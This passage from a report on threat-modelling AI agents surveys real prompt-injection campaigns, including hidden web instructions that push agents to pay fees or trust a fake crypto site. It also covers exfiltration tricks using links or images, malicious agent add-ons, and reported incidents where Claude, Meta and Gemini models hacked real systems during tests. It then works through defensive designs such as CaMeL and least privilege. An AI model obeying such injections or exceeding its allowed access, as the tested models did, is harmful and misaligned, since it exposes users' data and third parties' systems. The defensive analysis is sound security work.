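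1. Automation: is a program doing this?
2. Access: did the user get the account or permission honestly?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a normal user's?
4. Application: does the content break the rules?

The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are used mainly in the fourth layer. The first layer is likely to block a spammer who sends hundreds of test images. Blocked spammers can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may lead to a ban, a puzzle to solve or no immediate response. The case study describes a design and doesn't measure how much spam gets through, but it gives a concrete reason to doubt that attacks needing many queries and clear answers would work in practice.

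The second case study looked for adversarial examples in real use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" found 2 and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found 6. The researchers then turned to a security company that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

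The tricks on those 100 pages were crude. The most common were writing the company's name in a different style (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages used more than one trick, and six had neither a logo nor a company name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

The sample favours this conclusion because it contains only pages that left the system uncertain. A really good adversarial example would make the system confidently accept the page, so the researchers would never have seen it. They also admit that they can't be sure how anyone made a given page without asking the attacker. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

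The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector:

| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not described |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
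| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack in queries, but a threat model that limits an attacker only by queries leaves out skill and time. The winners' attack used the fewest queries, yet it took two specialists up to 84 working days between them, compared with 12 for the person in third place. The winners probably worked fewer days than that, because they spent some of the time waiting to see how others did. A criminal who didn't care about queries might still prefer the fourth team's approach.

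The claim about gradients is still repeated, but it has had little further testing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, but it relies on Apruzzese's earlier work for this.

The claim that real attackers don't use gradients also matters less than its prominence suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could change a file at random, keep the changes that help and repeat. Nasr's group broke most of the 12 defences it tested without using gradients, and an injection can be an ordinary English sentence. A system's owner would therefore be wrong to dismiss attacks on language models because criminals don't compute gradients. The economic half of the argument, that attackers choose the cheapest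 method that works, holds up better, and a threat model should identify that method for the particular system.

### How many published cases were crimes

Raff and colleagues examined cases that others had described as real-world attacks on machine learning. They took most of the cases from ATLAS and added some from well-known papers. They then kept only those that happened outside academic research and in which somebody intended harm, which left eight.

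- Three were academic experiments: copying a translation service, wearing a patterned hat to avoid face recognition, and fooling a system that recognises speakers by voice.
- In three, outsiders found a weakness and the company was able to respond. They concerned an antivirus product, a spam filter, and a face recognition company that had left its data and code open to anyone.
- One was a commercial dispute, in which Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results. Microsoft denied doing it in the way described.
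- One was a clear crime, the Shanghai tax fraud.

ATLAS collects cases to show what attackers could do, so much of it is research, and the figure of one crime in eight is not an estimate of how often attacks are malicious. Raff and colleagues also removed cases that relied on human effort alone, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users had taught to write racist messages. Tay learned from live tweets that no one checked, so this was a malicious poisoning attack, and it needed no algorithm. Counting only technically sophisticated attacks would leave out the simple ones that Apruzzese's group expects.

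The review is useful mainly for its remedies. For the tax fraud, Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key to sign with, which would have stopped the thieves no matter how good their videos were.

### Hidden instructions on live websites

Both papers appeared before many companies had agents that browse the web. Since then, security companies have started looking for indirect prompt injections outside the laboratory.

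Google published the results of the broadest search in April 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, had a language model judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and checked the results by hand. The phrase search alone was of little use because most matches were articles about prompt injection.

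Most of the remaining injections were not criminal. Many site owners were playing pranks, such as telling any AI reader to change its tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include certain facts or to recommend their business over competitors. Some wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on the reader's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

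The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. The archive also excludes most social media, anything behind a login, and private email, so the search could not have found an attack like EchoLeak. The search provides good evidence that crude injections exist on public websites, but little evidence about what companies receive by email.

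By July there were clearer signs of criminal intent. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In one, a site posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software and appeared high in search results. It contained instructions, hidden from people, for AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence with a card or cryptocurrency. In the other, a site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the real DeBank site.

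Zscaler tested both sites on 26 language models. Four models paid for the licence in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site, but only when they lacked the address of the real one. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for results from its own test.

It is unclear whether anyone lost money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site asked for. Card payments wouldn't show up in the wallet. The site also showed human visitors the same payment options, so even a matching payment might have come from a person.

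Later retellings left out this uncertainty. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". The entry's summary is labelled as AI-written. Anyone counting losses from such a database would include one that the original investigators never reported.

Other companies have reported similar findings. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports injections on the web, and Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* covers a Forcepoint report of hidden commands on live sites. Together they are strong evidence that indirect prompt injection is used outside research, but they provide much less information about how often it succeeds.

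### Tools for sale and malicious add-ons

The security company Proofpoint found people developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection on closed criminal forums, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives a starting price of about $150 a month.

An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not that the tool works or that anyone has bought it. Still, a rental market would change the economics that Apruzzese's group relied on. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without an obvious common mark, rather than calculating an adversarial example. If one developer can spread that cost over many subscribers, an attacker needs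 $150 and no particular skill.

The record on OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, contains both demonstrations and crimes, which are easy to confuse. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation with four new case studies and seven new entries for ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes the material as "OpenClaw incidents" and says the team looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on.

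At least one of the four was an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could get OpenClaw to run a script that added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts. An attacker could then send it commands. The case is still useful for finding chokepoints, because a control that blocks a necessary step works against both researchers and criminals.

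Criminals did attack OpenClaw's users, but with the simpler and older method of hiding malware in downloads. People can extend the agent with add-ons called skills, which they download from a public marketplace. The IT company Conscia reports that a single campaign put 341 malicious skills there, 12% of the total, and that later scans found over 800. Most of the 341 installed a known program that steals data from Apple computers.

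This fits the prediction that attackers prefer easy methods. It also shows why owners need to consider more than the model. Someone who had tested OpenClaw thoroughly against hidden instructions in web pages could still have lost their passwords by installing a skill.

### Incidents with no outside attacker

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

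In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Other developers had similar cases. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed one, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

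In these incidents, the source of harm was the system's own agent, working on the task its operators had set. Nobody sent a malicious message, stole a password or poisoned any data. A threat model normally starts with somebody who wants to do harm, but it can also include an entry for the agent, listing its goal, knowledge and capabilities as it would for an attacker. The agent's goal is to finish the task, its knowledge is whatever it can read, and its capabilities are its tools, accounts and network connections.

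Such an entry means the owner has to protect other people's systems as well as their own, so data flows that leave the system deserve as much attention as those that enter. Filters for malicious text don't help, because there is no malicious text to catch. Arguments about whether an attack is worthwhile don't apply in the usual way either, since an agent has no profit to weigh against the risk of arrest. Limits on the agent's tools and connections still work, whether a stranger has misled it or it has gone too far by itself.

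The entry also makes checkable assumptions explicit. For example, a tester could disprove "the test environment has no route to the internet" in a minute by opening an outside web page.

These cases provide little evidence of how likely an ordinary assistant is to do something similar, because the models were taking part in cybersecurity tests, where the task can be to break into a system. A customer-service assistant is not given that task, but it might still overreach in smaller ways, for example by emailing a customer's details to the wrong company while trying to trace a parcel.

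The security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried most about relying too much on language models. They expected to miss more real attacks as they handed more work to the models. This harm, too, can occur without anyone attacking the model.

### What the records leave out

Records of attacks include only those that somebody noticed and reported. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested that people were guessing, and the researchers dropped the question. If practitioners can't say whether they would notice an attack, a lack of reports doesn't show that attacks are rare.

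Even a complete list of attacks would not give an attack rate without a count of the systems exposed. Ten thefts would be a serious problem among 1,000 email assistants but a rare event among a million. Zscaler doesn't know how many agents visited the two sites. Conscia's 12% is a share of the skills on offer, and the share of users who installed a malicious one could be much higher or lower.

Motives are often unclear as well. Google's researchers had to guess whether an instruction to delete files was an attack, an experiment or a joke. An agent that followed the instruction would delete the files whatever the motive, but knowing the motive would help the agent's owner judge whether the writer will try again with a more effective instruction.

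How people label an incident also affects whether others can find it. A phishing page with a blurred logo is an evasion attack, but whoever reports it will probably call it phishing. The searches of the AI Incident Database for "evasion" would have missed such reports, which may partly explain why they found so few cases.

Much of the recent evidence comes from security companies, which have the same commercial motive here as when they publish demonstrations. Google shares that motive to some extent, so its finding that most injections were harmless is more persuasive.

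### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

The next table compares the 2023 survey with records of real events and with demonstrations. "Not asked" means the survey had no matching question.

| Source of harm | Access in the 2023 survey | Real events | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion without knowledge of the model's parameters | 34.6% of respondents | Phishing pages, the Shanghai tax fraud | Many |
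| Evasion with full knowledge | 4.1% | No confirmed case in the reviews by Apruzzese's and Raff's groups | Many |
| Poisoned training data | 6.6% gave outsiders direct access, but many more used public data | Tay | Several |
| Indirect prompt injection | Not asked | Many attempts on websites, losses unconfirmed | Many |
| Malicious add-ons | Not asked | Hundreds for OpenClaw | Some, such as the browser extension that faked clicks |
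| The system's own agent | Not asked | Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google | None needed |

All three kinds of evidence suggest that attackers usually work from outside, with little knowledge of the model. Few companies release their models' parameters, criminals in known attacks didn't need them, and most published attacks on agents assume only black-box access. A system's owner with limited time can safely start by considering a stranger who can send it text, images or files.

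Research demonstrations and records of real attacks differ most on data theft by prompt injection. Researchers have shown it repeatedly against major products, but Google found only a few crude attempts. There are at least three possible explanations. The real attacks may come by email, which Google's search couldn't cover. Criminals may be a year or two behind the researchers, as the tools on sale suggest. Or ordinary phishing and malware may still pay better, as they did for the people who attacked OpenClaw's users. A system's owner would respond differently to each, but the current records aren't enough to tell which is right.

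Opinions on poisoning also differ. The companies surveyed in 2020 worried about it most, while Raff and colleagues judged it unrealistic for most businesses and put its probability near zero. Grosse and colleagues found that almost half of their respondents took models from other organisations and trained them further. An attacker could poison such a model without touching the company's own data.

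None of these sources gives the share of a system's inputs that are attacks, which the break-even calculation needs. The owner of the email assistant could estimate part of it by copying Google's method: searching past emails for instructions addressed to an AI, discarding newsletters about AI security, and reading what is left. If a random sample of 10,000 emails contained none, the true rate of recognisable attempts would probably be below 3 in 10,000. The search would miss a polite request that happens to suit an attacker, but it would measure attempts against the company's own inbox.

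## A checklist and a threat model applied to the same assistant

Suppose a company is about to give the email assistant to its customer-service staff. The owner first goes through a published list of controls and then builds a threat model of the same system. This fictional example uses real controls, attacks and defences.

### Going through the control list

A control baseline is a minimum set of safeguards for a whole class of systems. The most usable one for this assistant is probably ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and each is divided into requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"). Some apply to developers and others to operators. The company is both, because it built the assistant around a rented model and runs it.

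The American equivalent isn't ready. NIST is writing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to a particular technology (*COSAiS Use Cases*). In January, NIST (2026) outlined an overlay for predictive AI, such as a model that screens job applicants. Agents come last in a planned series of five volumes, which NIST expects to finish in 2027. In October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed agents only as a proposed use case. Executive Gov reports that NIST's examples include an office copilot, so the eventual overlay should suit this assistant well.

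The owner therefore uses ETSI's list. Some of the results are:

| ETSI provision, in short | What the owner finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system has only the permissions it needs | The assistant can edit and delete customer records but only has to read them | Fail; the owner makes access read-only |
| An inventory of assets and connections | Nobody has listed the courier's tracking site | Fail; the owner adds it |
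| Logs of system and user actions | The company logs staff logins but not the assistant's use of tools | Fail; the owner adds tool logs |
| Incident and recovery plans | Neither plan mentions the assistant | Fail; the owner adds a way to switch it off |
| Checks on data and inputs | A filter scans incoming email for injections | Pass |
| Due diligence on outside providers | The company has reviewed the model's supplier | Pass |
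| Security testing before use | An outside firm tried 200 known injections and none worked | Pass |
| Analysis of threats | A document covers poisoning, model inversion and membership inference | Pass |

This is well worth a few days' work. Read-only access alone prevents the assistant from deleting the customer list, whether through an attack or a mistake by the model.

### How the assistant passes and still leaks

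A stranger then sends an email that looks like a complaint and contains a politely worded instruction. When a staff member asks the assistant to deal with it, the assistant looks up other customers and includes their details in its reply.

The controls all worked as described. The assistant needs to read email, look up customers and send replies, so each permission passes when the owner considers it alone. The filter missed the instruction because it resembled an ordinary request. The new logs recorded a look-up and a reply, both routine for the assistant. Its credentials were also valid, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent has authority to take.

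The threat analysis passed because it covered the three attacks that ETSI gives as examples. All three concern training data, and this company hasn't trained a model. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction, as a reason AI needs special attention, but not in any provision.

One broader provision does require developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as specially crafted inputs that cause errors or unintended outcomes. On a strict reading, the assistant never met this requirement. But the provision doesn't specify which attackers the system must withstand, the same fault Carlini and colleagues found in vague claims of robustness. ETSI publishes separate guidance on assessing conformity, which may lead some assessors to be stricter. ETSI also warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls.

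### Building the threat model

The owner begins by listing what the company wants to protect. Customer records come first, along with the mailbox, because its old emails contain many of the same details. The third asset is the company's reputation as a sender, because customers tend to believe messages from its address.

The next step is to list possible attackers and what each can do.

| Source of harm | Access | Goal |
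|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Can email the company | Customer details to sell |
| A customer | Can email the company and write delivery notes on an order | Another customer's address |
| Someone who controls a page the assistant opens | Can write anything on that page | Customer details to sell |
| The assistant itself | Can use its own tools | To finish the task |

The delivery notes are easy to overlook because they are in the company's own database, which a data flow diagram would normally show as trusted, even though customers wrote some of its contents. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a real attack of this kind on Salesforce's Agentforce. Researchers entered instructions in a web form for prospective customers, and the instructions stayed in the sales database until an employee asked the agent about that entry.

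The earlier diagram had trust boundaries where the prompt is assembled and where the model's output becomes an action. The owner now adds one where customers' notes leave the database and another at the window where staff read the assistant's answers. EchoLeak showed that such a window can leak data by loading an image.

The owner can then trace paths from untrusted text to harm:

1. An email makes the assistant look up customers and put their details in its reply.
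2. An email makes it look up customers and open a web address that contains their details.
3. An email makes it show the staff member an image whose address contains customers' details.
4. A delivery note or a web page starts any of the thefts above.
5. An email makes it send a customer a false message, such as a fake number to call for a refund.

Software can help trace paths in larger systems. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes an application as a list of facts, such as which agents take input from the internet and which tools each one has. Rules define what an attacker gains when certain facts hold, and a program chains the rules together from the attacker's starting point to the harm. The researchers used it on a trip planner and an automated email responder, and it produced paths that ended in stolen data and misinformation. But the program depends on the facts it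 is given, so if nobody records that customers write delivery notes, it can't find a path that starts with one.

Finally, the owner lists what the threat model leaves out. It excludes stolen staff passwords, because the control list deals with those, and break-ins at the model's supplier, because the company can't prevent them. It also excludes hidden behaviour in the supplier's model, although limits on the assistant's tools would reduce the damage. Without the list of exclusions, a manager might assume the threat model covered everything.

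### Ranking the paths

Suppose the company has 50,000 customers and receives 100,000 emails a year. If the owner searches 10,000 old emails as described earlier and finds no injections, the upper limit of 3 in 10,000 works out to at most about 30 injection attempts a year.

The single-try success rates in the earlier tests ranged from 0.2% for Opus 5 to 4.7% for Opus 4.5. These two rates come from different tests, and neither test was of this assistant, but they give a rough range. The owner also guesses that each leaked record costs the company $20.

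> Expected yearly cost = attempts × chance of success × records exposed × cost per record

The owner would expect 1.41 successful attacks a year from 30 attempts with a 4.7% success rate. If the look-up tool returns every matching record, one attack could expose all 50,000 customers and cost $1 million.

| Chance of success | One attack exposes every record | One attack exposes one record |
|---|---|---|
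| 4.7% | $1,410,000 | $28.20 |
| 0.2% | $60,000 | $1.20 |

Choosing the more resistant model reduces the expected cost by a factor of about 24, while limiting the look-up to one record reduces it by a factor of 50,000. The dollar figures are unreliable, because even a small leak has fixed costs and old emails don't show what attackers will do next year. But the comparison between the two measures doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The owner should limit the look-up before spending much time comparing models.

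A thoughtful assessor could have reached the same limit from ETSI's provision on permissions, but only by asking what a stranger could do with an unlimited look-up, which is the start of a threat model.

The false messages rank second. Each one probably reaches a single customer, but that customer could lose a lot of money.

### The lethal trifecta

All the thefts on the list need the three ingredients in the rule of thumb from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft whatever the attacker writes, which a filter can't guarantee. Willison notes that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade".

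The assistant has to read untrusted content, because customers' emails are untrusted. It also needs private data, because without it the assistant could explain the returns policy but not find a late parcel. That leaves its ability to send information out, which Willison considers the easiest of the three to restrict in general. The assistant would then draft replies for staff to send.

OpenAI did something similar with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer in this mode. The company's security chief says the setting isn't meant for everyone, because users lose some functions.

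It is hard to block every way an assistant can leak data. Anthropic had limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul got around this by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and getting Claude to spell out its user's name by following the links. Microsoft let Copilot Cowork email its own user without approval, but opening the message could load an image from an attacker's server, and the request for the image carried the user's data.

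Data can therefore leave the customer-service assistant by routes other than its send button, and an email to a colleague may be one of them. The trifecta also covers only data theft. Sending a customer a false message requires no private data, so an owner who relied on the trifecta alone would miss that attack.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

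- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email bot, so the rule is easy to apply here.

| Properties kept | Meta's version for an email bot | Effect on the customer-service assistant |
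|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads email only from trusted senders | It ignores most customers |
| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data | It can't look up an order |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Staff check every reply |

Only the last version would help this company much, and it depends on the staff. Willison reports on a study Anthropic published about its programming agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request for permission with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic used the study to argue for its automatic checker, which would have blocked 89% of the commands. The company's staff might do better than the testers, since a stranger's address in a reply may be easier to notice than a bad command. But if they caught only 13.6% of hijacked replies,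 the 1.41 successful attacks a year would fall only to 1.22.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers harms that the trifecta leaves out. Commenting later as simonw (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An assistant with no access to customer records could still send customers false messages. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection and doesn't replace older principles such as least privilege.

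### CaMeL

Another approach is to let the assistant read untrusted text but prevent that text from choosing its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* sets out six ways to do this. CaMeL, a design from 2025, is among the most thorough, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted content. It writes a short computer program for the task.
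2. When the program has to interpret an email or a web page, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The program stores the quarantined model's answer without showing it to the planning model.
4. Before each use of a tool, ordinary software checks where the data came from and whether a policy allows it to go to that destination.

Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. For a late parcel, the program might extract the order number from the email, look up the order, check the tracking page, draft a reply and send it to the customer. The owner could write the security claim from the theory section as a policy, with the same exceptions, and the software would enforce it directly.

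The main drawback is that the assistant has to plan before it reads. "Handle this complaint" gives the planning model very little information, so its program needs a branch for every kind of complaint. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that in tests on agents that operate a computer, this kind of planning raised the models' output from 13,120 tokens to 456,105, about 35 times as much. Most of those tokens came from the planner's long plans.

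Other tests also found that CaMeL provides strong security but uses many tokens and completes fewer tasks. *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a cheaper alternative, found that CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Three other defences completed more tasks under attack but let through between 214 and 676 attacks. *DefenseComposer* (2026) found that an agent using CaMeL completed only 30% of ordinary tasks without an attack. Stronger models may reduce these drawbacks, because Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the most capable models lost the least from a version of the design.

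CaMeL also has gaps, because its fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not their content. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, an assistant plans to email today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. CaMeL's data policies limit where private data goes, but they don't ensure that the message is accurate.

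A team of agents can lose CaMeL's protection even if each agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked one such team to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. An instruction hidden in a database ended up in the message that the coordinating agent wrote to the agent in charge of notifications. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so it also emailed the summary to an outside address. The researchers solved this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels.

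A partial copy of the design may not improve security. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that only checked commands before they ran, and found no measurable improvement. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, but a company that builds something "inspired by CaMeL" should still test it.

### One customer at a time

The list of paths suggests a simpler design. In every theft, the model chooses something that it doesn't need to choose, such as whose record to open, where to send the reply or which web address to visit. The owner can leave those choices to ordinary code:

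- Before the model reads an email, the program matches the sender's address to a customer. The model then sees that customer's record and earlier emails, and nobody else's.
- The program sends any reply to the address in the record. The model can't choose the recipient.
- The program builds the tracking page's address from the parcel number in the record and follows no links.
- Replies and the staff window show plain text, without images or links.
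- If the sender matches no customer, the assistant gives a general answer without opening any record.
- Each request starts a new session with no memory of the last one.

If a stranger forges a customer's address, the assistant writes to the real customer. A customer who hides an instruction in a delivery note can steal only their own data. In Meta's terms, the assistant keeps properties A and B and writes only to a trusted recipient, but that recipient changes with each request.

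This makes the assistant somewhat less useful. A customer who writes from a new address gets only a general answer, and someone asking about a gift that a friend ordered can't get details. Staff would have to handle those cases. The owner can estimate how many there are by reading a few hundred past complaints.

The design doesn't stop false messages. A stranger could forge a customer's address and make the assistant send that customer a fake refund number. The owner could have the program hold back any reply containing a phone number or bank details that aren't on the company's list. Other false messages would still get through, so the company shouldn't claim to have solved this problem.

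Current models rarely obey injections, so the owner might wonder whether any of this is necessary. Willison describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which all 720 injection attempts against three of its models in its programming agent failed. The attempts covered 72 scenarios, so if those are a random sample, up to about 4% of scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that the agent could recognise a malicious software package described as a normal part of running the tests. Results like these weaken the case for CaMeL in an ordinary company, because it is expensive. They weaken the case for the one-customer rule less, because it costs little and also limits the damage from mistakes that no attacker caused.

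### Testing the claim and revising the threat model

This design allows a quicker test than the earlier one with an invented customer. Its security against theft doesn't depend on the model resisting an injection, so a tester can assume that the attacker has fooled the model completely. The tester writes the worst possible tool requests by hand and gives them to the program that carries out actions. If any request sends the invented customer's phone number to an unlisted recipient, the security claim is false. The tester doesn't need to measure an attack success rate, and the result remains valid if the supplier changes the model. The full test by email is still necessary, in case data can leave by a route missing from the diagram.

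The threat model should also say what would make it out of date. For this assistant, the events would include:

- A vendor adds a tool or a permission.
- The company gives the assistant memory or a new kind of input, such as voicemail.
- Someone changes where its answers appear.
- Researchers publish an attack that follows a path this system also has.
- A test or an incident contradicts the claim.

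ETSI already requires threat modelling whenever someone introduces or updates a setting, but PromptArmor's survey of connectors showed that vendors often add tools without the customer doing anything. The owner should therefore have software compare the assistant's actual tools with the list in the threat model, perhaps every week.

### What makes a threat model useful

The control list and the threat model share several ideas, including least privilege. Both baselines include threat modelling as an item, although NIST doesn't count it among the controls a typical organisation already has. But the list only establishes whether each control is present, while the threat model traces an attacker's path through the system and shows what the permissions allow in combination.

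A list can require a threat model, but it can't supply the contents. The document that passed ETSI's provision at the start of this exercise was of no use to the owner. A useful one would meet these criteria:

- Readers can check each attacker's access against a diagram of the system.
- At least one path runs all the way from something the attacker controls to a specific harm.
- It makes a security claim that a described test could refute.
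- It lists what it leaves out, with reasons.
- Its ranking shows the assumptions, so that a reader who disagrees can change them.
- It helps to settle a decision about the design.
- It names the events that would require a new version.

These criteria follow from the evidence on vague claims, coverage scores and changing tools. Nobody has yet shown that threat models meeting these criteria prevent more attacks.

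### What the checklist does better

The threat model would probably not have revealed that the incident plan omitted the assistant. It wouldn't have revealed a shared administrator password or an untested backup either, because the owner was tracing text from strangers. Such lapses are common and can matter more than prompt injections. New York's cyber defenders stopped five account takeovers with a second login step, and criminals stole from OpenClaw's users with ordinary malware.

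A company with ten AI systems can also reuse the same checklist for each one, but it needs to trace attack paths separately for each system. Two assessors who check whether the company logs tool use should get the same answer, whereas two analysts may well rank threats differently. This makes checklists suitable for audits and for customers comparing suppliers. European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's requirements as national standards, so suppliers can now expect buyers to cite them.

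When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked developers at a small company what would make threat modelling practical, their answers included short training sessions, a connection to their ticketing system, and templates such as checklists. One wrote that templates "would make it so much easier". OpenAI's guide to securing agents also has a checklist of first actions for security chiefs.

The two tools work best when the checklist comes first. NIST's draft overlay assumes that an organisation already has a general baseline in place, and the assistant's threat model made a similar assumption when it excluded stolen passwords. If a thief can log in to the customer database directly, the assistant's care in choosing recipients won't protect the data.

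### Different analysts and outdated threat models

Critics of threat modelling can point out that the result depends heavily on who does it. Scandariato's student teams got very different results from the same method. A different analyst might not have thought of the delivery notes. Threat models also go out of date, and a team has little reason to update one after releasing its product.

Both problems are real, but a company can reduce them by deriving a checklist from the threat model. NIST is building its overlays in a similar way. It starts from its taxonomy of attacks, matches each attack to controls, sets aside those that organisations should already have, and adapts the rest to a particular use. Every control in the draft cites the attacks it addresses. The owner of the assistant can do the same with the paths:

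| Check | When | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The program fills in the recipient from the customer's record | Every release | Theft through a reply |
| The assistant can open only the courier's tracking page | Every release | Theft through a web address |
| Replies and the staff window show no images or links | Every release | Theft through an image |
| Every malicious request written by hand fails | Every release | Any theft that requires a forbidden action |
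| The assistant's tools match the list in the threat model | Every week | New paths that nobody has examined |

A developer with no security training could carry out most of these checks. Each is listed with what it prevents, so the team can see which checks to change when the threat model changes. A second analyst can also review five paths much faster than they can build a new threat model, which makes it easier to get another opinion.

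Any mistakes in the original analysis carry over to the derived list. The list also fits only this system. If the company copied it for a sales assistant that writes to people who aren't yet customers, the check on recipients would make no sense, because those people have no record. A team that dropped that check and kept the others would again have an assistant that passes its checklist but can send customer data to strangers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues have proposed research on threat modelling supported by checklists, so the benefit is plausible but not yet measured.
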